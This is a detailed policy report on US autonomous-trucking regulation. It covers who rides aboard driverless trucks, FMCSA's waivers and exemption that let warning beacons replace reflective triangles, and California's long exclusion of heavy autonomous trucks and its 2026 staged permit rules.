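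A factory-built truck simplifies one of the problems Aurora had with PACCAR. Volvo designs the truck and its backup systems and also runs the autonomous trucking business, so it doesn't need another manufacturer's agreement to remove the driver. It can also test the backups during the truck's normal development, and every truck should leave the factory with the same ones. A company that retrofits trucks has to add parts to a finished vehicle and show that they work with everything already there.

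The drawback is that a manufacturer needs years to develop a new truck and prepare a factory to build it, while Aurora bought existing tractors and had them converted. Volvo also still depends on a software developer. It works with both Aurora and Waabi, so its first driverless trucks may not use Waabi's system.

### Bot Auto, Plus and Torc

Bot Auto, Plus and Torc have all filed responder plans in Texas, and Bot Auto hauls commercial freight there. A company can do both while its trucks still carry safety drivers, so neither fact shows who is in the cab.

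Torc is a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, so it is more like Volvo than Kodiak, with the developer and the truck maker in the same group. Another developer, Plus, designs its system for truck makers to install. For both Torc and Plus, when the driver leaves will depend on the truck maker's backup brakes and steering as well as the software.

### Who was aboard

The table shows the latest known arrangement for each service. Nearly all the highway services had a person aboard on at least some trips, but those people had different responsibilities.

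| Operator | Route | Person aboard | Last change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora, Peterbilt trucks | Dallas–Houston and other Texas and Arizona routes | Observer in the driver's seat | May 2025, when the observer moved from the back |
| Aurora, International trucks | Dallas–Houston at first | Nobody in the driver's seat; a roadside specialist sometimes rides in the back | July 2026, when the service began |
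| Kodiak, for Atlas | Private roads in the Permian Basin | Nobody | December 2024, when regular driverless work began |
| Kodiak, highway trucks | Dallas–Houston, Dallas–Laredo and others | Safety driver, or a "safety observer" who can take control | August 2026, when daily preparation runs began; empty cabs planned by the end of 2026 |
| Volvo and Waabi | Dallas–Houston | Presumably a safety driver | October 2026, when the service began; Volvo plans driverless operation in early 2027 |

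## The federal roadside warning rule and the other jobs of a truck driver

When a heavy truck breaks down on a highway, federal law requires its driver to put warning devices on the road within ten minutes, which a truck with an empty cab can't do. In early 2023, Aurora first asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to accept a substitute, and it got long-term permission in October 2026.

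### What the rule requires

The rule, 49 CFR 392.22(b), applies to any stop on the roadway or shoulder except an ordinary stop in traffic. The driver must switch on the hazard flashers and then place warning devices at set points in front of and behind the truck. Under a second rule, the accepted devices are currently three reflective triangles or at least six fusees (road flares). A third rule requires exterior lamps to burn steadily. A company that wants to use flashing lights in place of the triangles or fusees therefore needs relief from all three rules.

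Placing the devices on the road matters most where approaching drivers can't see far ahead. A triangle placed before a bend can warn them before the truck comes into view, and the rule changes the placement when a truck stops within 500 feet of a curve or hilltop. But someone has to walk along the road to place the devices, and Waabi told FMCSA it was "extremely dangerous" to send truck drivers 100 feet along a highway, sometimes at night or in severe weather.

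### The evidence for beacons

FMCSA (2023) announced that Waymo and Aurora had applied for a five-year exemption to use amber beacons, which are flashing lights mounted high on the cab. The companies submitted two studies from 2022, and FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) describes both.

In a test sponsored by Waymo, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute compared warning beacons with triangles on a closed track. The 48 participants, half driving by day and half at night, came upon a stopped truck on the shoulder, in the lane ahead, or on the shoulder after a curve. They generally preferred the beacons, but when asked which device better signaled a stopped truck, 8 out of 10 of those who answered chose triangles. When the truck was past the curve in daylight, all 12 drivers in the triangle group detected and recognized it, compared with 9 of the 12 in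 the beacon group.

The gap is worrying, but the groups were small. If the devices were equally good and three of the 24 drivers were going to miss the truck with either one, chance alone would put all three in the beacon group about 11% of the time.

Aurora ran its study on Interstate 45 in Texas, where it parked a truck on the right shoulder and used sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. The motorists didn't know about the study. Aurora tested a straight stretch, a left curve, a right curve and the far side of a hill, each by day and by night. Each of the eight tests ran for eight minutes with beacons and eight with triangles, so Aurora tested the beacons for only 64 minutes in total.

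Overall, the response rate was 2.75% higher for the beacons. They did slightly worse in five of the eight tests, which FMCSA counted against them. This is weak evidence too, because if the two devices were equally good, the beacons would still do worse in five or more of the eight tests about 36% of the time.

Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device, so nobody could tell whether motorists were reacting to the device or to the truck. If most people move over for any large truck on the shoulder, beacons and triangles will produce similar results even if neither has any effect.

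### Why FMCSA refused

Of the 51 comments FMCSA received, 25 supported the request, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. The supporters included most of the autonomous truck developers, the National Fraternal Order of Police and PACCAR. PACCAR's later request for an observer in Aurora's trucks was therefore probably not a general objection to driverless trucking. Those with concerns included transport unions, truck safety groups and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA). They worried that a trailer or a bend could hide the lights, that an electrical fault could disable them, and that motorists might learn to ignore them.

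In December 2024, FMCSA denied the companies' request. It objected to the studies and to the breadth of the exemption, which would have covered every similar company in the country and "any configuration of similar effectiveness", making it hard to monitor. The companies also hadn't shown that an automated truck would switch on the beacons by itself, because people had apparently switched them on in both studies.

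FMCSA also pointed out that a beacon on the cab is farther from approaching traffic than a triangle behind the trailer. With a standard 53-foot trailer and a triangle 100 feet behind it, the difference is at least 153 feet, which a car at 65 mph covers in 1.6 seconds. To get the same warning, motorists must be able to see the beacon from that much farther away. This should be easy on a clear, straight interstate but may be impossible on a sharp bend.

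Aurora and Waymo said, however, that the beacons would come on immediately, whereas a driver may take up to ten minutes to set out triangles. Whether beacons or triangles work better therefore depends on the road and on how soon after the stop the next car arrives.

Aurora sued the Department of Transportation and FMCSA in January 2025, according to CDLLife's *Aurora granted exemption from reflective triangles for autonomous trucks*.

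### How driverless trucks ran in Texas meanwhile

Aurora launched its driverless service that April, more than five months before it had any relief from the rule. Launching did not violate 392.22(b), which applies only when a truck stops and then requires someone to put out the triangles within ten minutes.

From mid-May an observer sat in the driver's seat and could have climbed down to put out the warning devices. The rule assigns that job to "the driver", but FMCSA would be unlikely to object if someone else aboard did it. The observer was therefore useful to Aurora for a reason unrelated to PACCAR's prototype parts.

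The first 19 days are harder to explain, because an observer rode in the back on only some trips. On a trip with nobody aboard, Aurora would have needed people who could reach the truck within ten minutes. At 65 mph, a crew covers just under 11 miles in that time, so crews waiting along the route could be no more than about 22 miles apart, even if they set off instantly. Covering the roughly 240-mile route between Dallas and Houston this way would cost far more than putting one person in the cab. A single support vehicle following the truck would be cheaper, but it would still need a driver.

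TuSimple and Starsky had support vehicles close by when they ran trucks with empty cabs. The roadside warning rule didn't apply to Kodiak's sand trucks because it covers stops on highways and they ran on private roads.

### From a waiver to a five-year exemption

FMCSA changed course in October 2025, under a new administration, and gave Aurora a three-month waiver, the longest the law allows. CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* reported that Aurora then said it would move to dismiss its lawsuit. The dispute seems to have ended without a court deciding whether the refusal was lawful.

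FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) set the height, color, brightness and power supply of the beacons. Other companies could use the waiver if they notified the agency and certified that they met the waiver's conditions, and Kodiak did so. FMCSA continued to issue waivers, and the last ran until October 9, 2026, according to its *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026).

FMCSA (2026) explained in an April letter to Aurora why it now accepted what it had previously refused. The conditions addressed several of its objections. Companies had to identify themselves, give the beacons redundant power, report how the beacons performed, and operate mainly on interstates, which have fewer sharp curves and crests.

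But the agency was still relying on the same two studies. In 2024 it had counted the straight-road results against the beacons. In 2026 it called those differences, which were less than 0.4 percent, immaterial. This is the better reading of such small differences, though it doesn't make up for the lack of a test without any device.

FMCSA added that research had never established whether triangles improve safety. That helps Aurora's case, because the legal test is whether the substitute is likely to be at least as safe as the existing rule. If triangles have little effect on safety, beacons can pass the test with a similarly small effect.

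The letter also used the words "never occurred previously" to describe a truck operating without a driver who could place warning devices. This is hard to reconcile with the Starsky and TuSimple runs, unless FMCSA was counting the people in the vehicles around those trucks.

Aurora applied for a five-year exemption that spring. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) gives Aurora's results from the first waiver. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles and used their beacons for nearly 10 hours. Aurora reported no faults and no collisions while the trucks were stopped with the beacons on.

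Those hours are useful evidence that the lights switch on and keep working, but they provide almost no evidence about crashes. Even if motorists hit stopped trucks at the very high rate of once every three and a half hours on average, 10 hours would pass without a crash about 6% of the time.

Safety drivers must also have been aboard for many of the 500,000 miles, because Aurora had logged fewer than 440,000 driverless miles in total by the end of June 2026.

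Commenters also disagreed about the new application. CDLLife quoted the Texas Trucking Association, which thought the beacons were at least as effective as the existing devices and might eventually suit all trucks. Another commenter feared that drivers would sometimes get dangerously close before recognizing a stopped vehicle.

FMCSA granted the exemption in October 2026 (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*). It runs from October 7, 2026, to October 7, 2031 (Cruz, 2026, *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*). The table uses Cruz's account of the exemption's terms.

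| | Request refused in 2024 | First waiver, October 2025 | Exemption, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could use it | Any company running Level 4 trucks, without notifying FMCSA | Aurora, and companies that notified FMCSA and certified compliance | Aurora, and companies that notify FMCSA and show compliance |
| Where | Nationwide | Mainly interstates, plus other validated roads when necessary | Each truck's validated operating area |
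| Beacon design | Flexible | Fixed height range, color and brightness, with redundant power | Set mounting points, color and brightness, with redundant power |
| Latest time to switch on | "Immediately", by the companies' account | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Reporting | Too little, in FMCSA's view | Crashes within five days, and a report after each term | Certain crashes within five days, and annual reports |

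The shorter time limit is sensible but easy to meet, because a working system needs only seconds. OOIDA opposed the exemption, arguing that Aurora's evidence didn't cover enough kinds of weather, light, traffic and road. That criticism of the two studies is still fair, but five years of reports should give FMCSA much better data if the companies' fleets grow as planned.

### Inspections without a driver

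The waiver left the rest of the federal trucking rules in force, and many of them were written for trucks with a person aboard. At a roadside inspection, for example, an officer may ask the driver to produce documents, work the lights or press the brake pedal.

The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which writes the inspection standards that officers across North America use, introduced a separate inspection procedure for autonomous trucks in 2022. Company employees who have taken the alliance's training inspect the truck before it leaves, and again at set intervals on longer trips. The truck can proceed only if they find no defects, whereas an ordinary truck can continue after a roadside inspection with minor ones. The truck then signals to officers that it has passed, and can normally skip fixed inspection sites. Officers can still stop it if they see an imminent hazard, or inspect it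 after a crash.

The procedure suits a truck that leaves from a staffed terminal, and it should catch a worn tire before the trip instead of halfway through. Its weakness is that the inspectors work for the company that wants the truck to leave on time. Occasional checks by officers would show whether the inspectors were strict enough.

Kodiak is connecting its trucks to PrePass, a service that lets trucks bypass weigh stations. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *PrePass, Kodiak Connect Driverless Trucks to Roadside Enforcement* (2026), enforcement agencies will be able to verify a Kodiak truck's enhanced inspection and then decide whether the truck may bypass a roadside site. California still requires autonomous trucks to pull in at its patrol stations.

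Cargo checks are a smaller problem. Federal rules require drivers to recheck the load within the first 50 miles and periodically after that, unless the trailer is sealed and the driver has been ordered not to open it. Much of the freight between terminals can travel in sealed trailers. A flatbed load held down by straps would still need rechecking, so someone would have to meet the autonomous truck along the road.

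### Hours, licenses and whether a human is needed

Federal rules on working hours, commercial licenses, medical fitness and drug testing all regulate drivers. In 2018 the Department of Transportation took the position that a "driver" need not be human, and that these rules don't apply to a truck that needs no human driver. Under this interpretation, an automated truck can run through the night without breaking the 11-hour driving limit because no human is driving.

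FMCSA's later decisions are consistent with this, since waiving the triangle rule for trucks with nobody aboard would make little sense if another federal rule already required a driver. The FMCSA waiver also bars certain operations that would need a special license endorsement "if a human driver were present", including pulling double trailers or driving a tank truck, so part of the licensing system still limits what the truck may do. In its five-year application, Aurora asked to lift the limits on tank trucks and on double and triple trailers.

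The hours limits still apply to a safety driver, but it is less clear how they apply to an observer. The rules define driving time as time spent at the driving controls of a truck in operation. Aurora's observer sat at the controls, though Aurora said that person wasn't driving. A cautious company would count those hours as driving time. Someone in the back seat is not at the controls, which may be another advantage of Aurora's newer arrangement on a 15-hour run to Phoenix.

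### Plans for a national rule

A policy position is easier to reverse than a regulation, and the beacon exemption solves just one problem. FMCSA said in 2024 that it was working on a wider rule for companies that operate automated trucks. *FMCSA's 2026 regulatory agenda* (Wolfe, July 2026) still listed autonomous vehicle rules among those to watch for the rest of the year.

That September the department published a strategy with plans for driverless-truck regulations, freight corridors across state lines and federal safety standards (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*). Garner-Bunch (2026), in *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*, described the strategy as a clearer path from limited deployments toward broader ones, but it doesn't change the rules that companies must follow.

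U.S. Representative Vince Fong of California introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act in July 2025. The bill would let Level 4 and 5 trucks travel between states with no human aboard, and would override state laws that prevent this.

The case for a national rule is strongest on long routes. A truck from Fort Worth to Phoenix crosses three states, and putting a driver aboard at one border and taking them off at the next would be impractical. The beacon waiver dealt with a small version of this problem, because no state could enforce a conflicting law against interstate freight moving under the waiver. States could decide whether to apply it to freight that stayed within their borders.

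The main argument against quickly overriding state requirements is that there is little to replace them. Truck safety groups told FMCSA in the beacon dispute that automated trucks had no performance standards to meet. If Congress overrode the states before such standards existed, companies could certify their own trucks everywhere, much as they do in Texas. Some unions also wanted a national process, but they argued that larger studies and a full rulemaking should come before any change to the warning rule. The developers wanted permission to operate in the meantime.

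## Why California kept heavy autonomous trucks off its roads until 2026

From September 2014 until April 2026, the rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred companies from running heavy trucks in autonomous mode on the state's roads, even with a safety driver at the wheel. The statute behind the rules set no weight limit.

### The 2012 statute and the weight limit

California passed a law on autonomous vehicles five years before Texas did. The California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012) records that Senate Bill 1298 passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 2 and the Senate by 33 to 0, and that the governor approved it on September 25, 2012. Until then, the state had neither banned nor specifically regulated autonomous vehicles.

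The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) let manufacturers test "any vehicle" with autonomous technology if they carried $5 million of insurance and put a driver in the driver's seat. That driver had much the same duties as a test driver today. A tractor-trailer with a commercially licensed safety driver would have met those terms.

But the law also required DMV to write detailed rules, and the first set took effect on September 16, 2014. The weight limit seems to date from then. The California Code of Regulations' *Vehicles Excluded from Testing and Deployment* barred any vehicle with a gross vehicle weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more. The rating is the most a vehicle may weigh when loaded, so a truck rated above the limit was barred even when empty. The same list also excluded vehicles with interstate operating authority, which would probably have ruled out many long-haul trucks.

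Having a safety driver aboard did not exempt a truck from the ban, because California classifies a vehicle by what its system is designed to do. A Level 4 prototype counted as an autonomous vehicle no matter how closely someone supervised it. Companies could still have people drive the same truck manually.

News reports sometimes misstated the rule. In September 2023, FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California* reported that heavy autonomous trucks "still must have human safety drivers", when they could not run on the state's roads at all. Bloomberg Law's *California Senate Votes to Require Drivers in Autonomous Trucks* (2023) correctly reported that none were operating there.

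Meanwhile, DMV had moved much faster with cars. From April 2018 it could let a company test a light vehicle with nobody aboard.

### What DMV gave as its reason

In 2019 the California DMV opened its autonomous vehicle program to goods vehicles rated below 10,001 pounds. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* acknowledged that the DMV's restrictions had forced some truck developers to test in other states. When developers asked the DMV to admit heavy trucks too, it answered that such trucks raised "unique safety concerns" and needed separate rules. The *Final Statement of Reasons* repeats that answer several times without naming the concerns.

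The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 316* (2023), an analysis of a later bill, gives a simpler reason for the limit, which is that heavier vehicles can do much more damage in a collision. That is a good reason for caution but a weaker one for barring even supervised tests for more than 11 years. The limit also treated a large delivery van the same as a loaded tractor-trailer several times its weight.

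In 2019 the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, called autonomous trucks premature. The California DMV replied that the union had offered no data or examples to show that testing was unsafe, but the department offered none to justify excluding heavy trucks.

Slow rulemaking may be part of the explanation. Earl Adams Jr., a former chief counsel at FMCSA, said that California wanted to understand what it was regulating and "it just took time", according to FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. Adams now works for the developer PlusAI, which has reason to stay on good terms with the DMV. Still, his account fits the order in which the DMV worked: supervised cars in 2014, driverless cars in 2018, light delivery vehicles in 2019, and workshops that covered heavy trucks in 2023. A 2017 bill, AB 1141, would have required standards for autonomous freight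 vehicles by September 30, 2018, but died in an Assembly committee.

### Testing in other states

Kodiak, Embark, Starsky and TuSimple told the California DMV in 2019 that its restrictions had forced many companies to move their testing teams elsewhere. TuSimple, based in San Diego, tested in Arizona, and Kodiak, also based in California, went to Texas. California DMV (2025) named Texas, Arizona and Arkansas as states where manufacturers were testing heavy trucks.

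Heavy Duty Trucking linked Texas's rise as a testing center to California's ban. The ban can't be the whole explanation, because Pittsburgh-based Aurora chose Texas too. Texas also had a permissive law and a busy freight route between Dallas and Houston.

Texas also let developers earn money while they tested. California's 2019 rules barred them from charging for deliveries during testing, and the four truck companies objected to that as well. If California had lifted only the weight limit, testing there would still have been more expensive than in Texas.

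### The bills to keep a person aboard

Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced AB 316 on January 26, 2023, the day before the DMV held a workshop on whether to admit heavy autonomous trucks. The trucks were already barred, so her bill to require a person aboard would have limited only what the DMV could allow later.

| Bill | Where it required a person aboard | Votes | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
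| AB 316 (2023) | Autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more | Assembly 69–4, Senate 36–2 | Vetoed September 22, 2023 |
| AB 2286 (2024) | The same vehicles | Passed both houses | Vetoed September 27, 2024 |
| AB 33 (2025) | Autonomous deliveries of goods to homes and businesses | Assembly 57–7, Senate transportation committee 10–3 | Moved to the inactive file September 9, 2025 |
| SB 1246 (2026) | Nowhere; it set rules for remote staff and emergency access | Senate 27–9, then passed the Assembly | Sent to the governor |

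According to Smart Cities Dive, AB 316 would have kept a safety driver aboard until the DMV had reported on safety and jobs, the legislature had held a hearing, and the state had passed a new law. The report would have been due by 2029 or five years after testing began, whichever was later. The DMV issued its first heavy-truck testing permits in August 2026, so the report would not have been due until August 2031.

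The bill originally defined a "human safety operator" as someone with the right license and training in how to operate the vehicle and shut it off. Like the failed Texas bills, this definition didn't explicitly require the operator to watch the road or sit in the driver's seat.

Governor Gavin Newsom (2023), in *AB 316 Veto Message*, called the bill unnecessary because the DMV already had enough authority. The 2012 statute supports him, since it let the DMV require a driver in the seat of a vehicle designed to run without one if the department judged that necessary for safety. AB 316 would have added a ban on the DMV deciding that the driver could leave.

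Both houses had passed the bill by more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, according to Land Line's *California Senate advances autonomous trucks restriction*, but they did not override the veto by the March 3, 2024, deadline. The votes may overstate the bill's support, since Land Line was already predicting a veto and some members may have expected one too.

AB 2286 was nearly identical to the earlier bill, but its reporting date was 2030 instead of 2029. In *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) noted that 35 jurisdictions had authorized tests of heavy autonomous trucks and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. He also wrote that his office had offered several rounds of amendments without success. By then, the DMV had published draft rules.

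Aguiar-Curry's third attempt, AB 33, dropped the weight threshold and sought to ban driverless deliveries. CalMatters' *AB 33* reports penalties of $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 for each later one. The ban might not have covered trips between two freight terminals, but the bill would also have stopped the DMV from issuing deployment permits for driverless goods delivery until the legislature passed another law. The bill never reached a final Senate vote, and AGORA's *California AB 33 (Autonomous Vehicles 2024)* lists it as defunct.

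SB 1246, a 2026 bill by Senator Dave Cortese, would require remote staff to work in the United States and hold California licenses, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). Commercial autonomous vehicles would also need a manual override so that first responders or a local technician could steer, brake and move them. Those rules would apply from July 2028.

### Whether a person makes the truck safer

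The California Labor Federation, a co-sponsor of AB 316, argued that the trouble robotaxis had caused in San Francisco would be far worse with an 80,000-pound truck. It warned that a truck braking suddenly on a freeway could cause mass casualties, and that hackers could use one as a weapon. It argued that a person aboard could take over if the system malfunctioned or someone hijacked it.

The committee's crash figures support the concern about severity, since 83% of the people killed in large-truck crashes in 2020 were outside the truck. But a person in the cab might be able to do little about sudden braking. The Utah and federal stopping distances imply that a loaded truck braking hard slows by roughly 7 to 11 mph every second. If the driver took 1.7 seconds to respond, as Uber's operator did in Tempe, the truck would already have slowed by 12 to 18 mph.

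A person aboard would be more useful when there is more time to act, such as when a truck stalls in a lane or a tire catches fire. The committee noted that truck drivers must carry fire extinguishers. It cited 560 deaths from vehicle fires in 2018, but that figure covers all vehicles, and the committee had no count of fires that truckers put out.

Developers answered that keeping autonomous trucks off the road also leads to deaths. Jeff Farrah of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association called AB 316 "a preemptive technology ban" and cited more than 4,400 deaths on California's roads the previous year, according to CCJ's *California driverless truck ban heads to state Senate*. Most of those deaths probably did not involve trucks. Nationally, crashes involving large trucks and buses accounted for about 13% of road deaths in 2020, and the same share in California would be about 580 deaths.

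Better truck driving could prevent only some fatal truck crashes. Investigators recorded a driver-related factor, such as speeding, for 32% of the truck drivers in fatal crashes, compared with 55% of the car drivers. For 63% of the trucks, the critical event was that something else was in the truck's lane or moving into it. An automated truck might react faster in that situation, but so might a human-driven truck with automatic emergency braking.

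Farrah also compares driverless trucks with trucks driven by people, but the relevant comparison is with autonomous trucks that have a safety driver aboard, which AB 316 would have allowed. Deaths caused by human truckers are a reason to use better software, but they don't show that removing its supervisor would make the truck safer. The mandate's main harm to safety would have been indirect, because companies that couldn't save on wages would have had less reason to buy the trucks.

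### Whether the law should protect the job

The Teamsters usually made the safety and job arguments together. In a statement carried by AJOT, Peter Finn, a union vice president, presented safe roads and drivers' livelihoods as causes that anyone could support. But if a truck becomes safer with nobody aboard, safety is no longer a reason to keep the driver, who would still lose the job.

Under the bills, the DMV's report would have covered employment as well as safety, so legislators could have kept the safety-driver requirement to protect jobs even if the department found the trucks safe.

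Fortune (2023) reported that Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, who led the Labor Federation, estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in California. That seems too high for long-haul trucking alone. A study from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business group that opposed the bill, estimated that about 461,000 long-distance drivers were at risk, apparently across the whole country. Fletcher's number is more plausible if automation also replaces local and delivery drivers, since the bill covered the larger vehicles they drive.

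The business group's argument about jobs is weak. Its study predicted at least $6.5 billion in added economic activity for California, but only 2,400 new jobs. It also predicted that long-distance drivers would move into local work, which assumes that local trucks won't be automated. In other research the committee cited, 40% of the long-haul workers interviewed lived in rural areas, where there may be few local driving jobs.

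Chris Spear, president of the American Trucking Associations, told Congress that autonomous trucks would not displace drivers, according to Transport Topics' *California Passes Similar AV Legislation Vetoed Last Year*. His claim is hard to reconcile with the business case for these trucks, since labor makes up about 40% of trucking costs and much of the saving from automation comes from needing less labor.

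The trucking industry also cites the difficulty of keeping drivers. Annual turnover at long-haul companies has been nearly 100%, but the committee blamed low pay and the use of independent contractors. High turnover is therefore poor evidence of a shortage of people able to do the work. It could still soften job losses, because companies could shrink their workforce by hiring fewer replacements instead of laying people off.

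Protecting drivers' incomes is a reasonable aim, but requiring someone in every cab is an expensive way to do it. The requirement would also have drivers monitor the system instead of driving, and people monitor badly when failures are rare. Newsom treated jobs as a separate problem and told the state's labor agency to develop recommendations with unions and companies.

### Whether to trust the regulator

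Business groups argued that safety experts at the DMV and the highway patrol, rather than legislators, should set the standards. An agency can also change a rule as evidence comes in, while changing AB 316's requirements would have taken a new law, even if the evidence was overwhelming.

The committee's best reply was DMV's record with robotaxis. As of March 2023, the department had never suspended a permit because of how a vehicle drove. Cars had stalled for hours, entered a construction zone and, in one case, driven away from a police stop. DMV had often expanded the company's permission within weeks of such incidents. That changed a month after Newsom's first veto, when DMV suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged and seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco.

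### How the draft rules changed

California's DMV published the first draft of its rules for heavy autonomous trucks on August 30, 2024, while AB 2286 was before the legislature and the governor. It revised the rules three times before adopting them.

| Published | Comments closed | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 30, 2024 | October 14, 2024 | Lifted the weight exclusion, but kept heavy trucks to roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more |
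| April 25, 2025 | June 9, 2025 | Replaced the 50 mph limit with approved routes, including some local streets |
| December 3, 2025 | December 18, 2025 | Revised the reporting of system failures and the handling of police notices |
| January 21, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | Loosened the wording on safety cases and gave companies time to set up their reporting |

The change to the road limit probably mattered most to freight companies. Few warehouses open onto a 50 mph road, so under the first draft a human would often have had to drive the first and last miles. The April version let driverless trucks use even 25 mph streets on the shortest route between a freeway and a depot, warehouse or fueling station. It also let developers charge for hauling freight during testing.

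San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, objected that the DMV had accepted industry arguments and dropped a requirement for an indicator on the outside of the vehicle. Firefighters could have used it to tell whether the automated system was engaged and whether the vehicle would stay stopped.

In January, California's DMV removed the word "completed" from its description of a safety case, because companies must keep refining the case for as long as they use the system. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026) adds that companies must explain how their evidence supports the case but need not submit all of it. This is practical, since the full evidence might run to thousands of technical documents, but it makes the DMV rely more on each company's account of its own testing.

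The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the rules on April 28, 2026. The Teamsters called the decision "reckless" and promised to fight it in court, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*.

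## California's 2026 rules: a safety driver first, then a staged removal

The rules that California approved on April 28, 2026 require every company testing a heavy autonomous truck to start with a safety driver. The company can apply to remove the driver after 500,000 miles of supervised driving, and can apply to put the truck into ordinary commercial service after another 500,000 miles without a safety driver. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an overview by the law firm Covington, describes this as the state's first pathway for heavy autonomous trucks.

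| | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permit | Drivered Testing Permit | Driverless Testing Permit | Deployment Permit |
| Safety driver | Required | Not required | Not required if the truck is designed to run without one |
| Miles needed before applying | None on public roads | 500,000 with a safety driver | The same 500,000, plus 500,000 driverless |
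| Minimum share in California | None | 100,000 | 100,000 from each testing stage |
| Safety case | Description required | Fuller description required | Fuller description required |
| Basic fee | $3,600 | $3,600 | $3,275 |
| Term | Two years | Two years | Until suspended, revoked or surrendered |

For cars, the requirement is 50,000 miles per stage, a tenth of the figure for trucks, according to California DMV.

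### Testing with a safety driver

The first permit requires no public-road mileage, but the company must already have tested its trucks under controlled conditions that resemble, as closely as practicable, the roads and weather it plans to test in. It also needs $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and federal and California carrier numbers. The basic fee covers up to 10 trucks and 20 test drivers, and each further batch of up to 10 trucks and 20 drivers costs $50.

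The company must also describe its safety case, even though a person will be watching the truck. California DMV asks for evidence in five areas:

- functional safety, which concerns what happens when a part fails;
- safety of the intended function, which concerns mistakes the system can make when nothing is broken;
- artificial intelligence safety, which concerns risks particular to machine learning;
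- cybersecurity; and
- operational safety, which concerns how the company runs and maintains its trucks.

The second area would cover an error like the software's misjudgment in Tempe. At this stage the company can leave out some topics that matter mainly after the driver is removed, such as remote operations.

Each test driver needs an individual state permit and must carry a copy in the truck. To qualify, the driver must have:

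- held a valid license for the previous three years;
- no more than one violation point on their record;
- no at-fault crash in which someone was injured or killed;
- no conviction for driving under the influence, and no license suspension or revocation for it, in the previous 10 years; and
- completed the company's training program.

A company must enroll its test drivers in a state program that alerts employers to changes in their driving records. Drivers of heavy trucks must also join a drug and alcohol testing program that meets federal standards. The company must immediately remove a driver who breaks the program's rules or otherwise stops qualifying.

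Training must include time behind the wheel with someone experienced in the company's system, who teaches what it can and cannot do. The company must also match the instruction to the driver's experience and the maturity of the technology. This is sensible, because supervising a prototype that often makes mistakes differs from supervising one that rarely does.

These requirements screen out people with bad driving records well, but they do less to prevent automation complacency, which can affect a careful driver with a clean record. California doesn't require the safeguards that Uber adopted after the Tempe crash, such as a second person aboard and shorter shifts. One person could supervise a truck alone for up to 11 hours in an interstate shift.

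The rules require a company that uses remote drivers to assess the risk of fatigue among them and explain how it will reduce it. They set no matching requirement for the safety driver in the cab, even though that job may be duller. The DMV could still raise the subject when it reviews a company's safety case.

### How long the miles take

Suppose a company tests 10 trucks, each driving 400 miles a day in autonomous mode. Together they cover 4,000 miles a day.

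| | Miles | Days of driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum in California for the first stage | 100,000 | 25 |
| Whole first stage, all in California | 500,000 | 125 |
| Minimum in California for both stages | 200,000 | 50 |
| Both stages, all in California | 1,000,000 | 250 |

Driving 400 miles a day is realistic. At California's 55 mph speed limit for tractor-trailers, it takes a little over seven hours, well within the 11-hour limit. The full 500,000 miles would take about 9,100 hours at that speed, or four and a half years of work for one full-time driver.

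A real company would probably take longer. If its trucks were available on only 70% of days, the minimum for the first stage would take 36 days and the full distance would take 179. The second stage could go faster because a truck without a driver doesn't have to stop for the driver to rest. Running 20 hours a day at 55 mph, 10 trucks could cover 500,000 miles in about 46 days.

The weather may matter more than the size of the fleet. The miles must cover the whole operational design domain, including every condition in which the company wants to run without a driver. A company that drove its 100,000 California miles in September might see almost no rain. It would then have to wait for winter, rely on wet-weather miles from another state, or ask for a permit that excluded rain.

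The rules require a company to drive at least 200,000 or 600,000 test miles in California before deployment, depending on how they are read. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, gives the lower figure, as part of a one-million-mile minimum. That figure assumes a company can count 400,000 out-of-state miles toward each stage. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows up to 400,000 out-of-state miles "on either" testing permit, which could also mean one allowance for both stages. In that case, the 10 trucks would need 150 days to drive the California miles instead of 50.

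The more generous reading seems right, since FreightWaves described the proposed driverless stage as having "the same out-of-state maximum" as the first. That reading also fits the rule's separate minimum of 100,000 California miles, which would have little purpose if companies had to drive 600,000 there anyway.

### Whether Texas miles would count

The out-of-state allowance could save Aurora and Kodiak months of testing, because both already drive long distances in Texas. To use it, a company must show that it tested on public roads in conditions the same as or comparable to those it plans for California. To decide whether conditions are comparable, the California DMV looks at road type, speeds, lane use, climate, signs and markings.

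A desert interstate in west Texas may be a good match for one in southeastern California. The Dallas-to-Houston route is a weaker match for the long, steep grades of Tejon Pass, north of Los Angeles. Speed could also be an issue, since trucks in Texas can often drive faster than 55 mph.

The company's summary of its out-of-state testing covers the year before its application, so older miles probably don't count. Kodiak has driven between Dallas and Houston for years, but would have to rely on its most recent miles. Its driverless work for Atlas doesn't count, because those trucks run on private roads.

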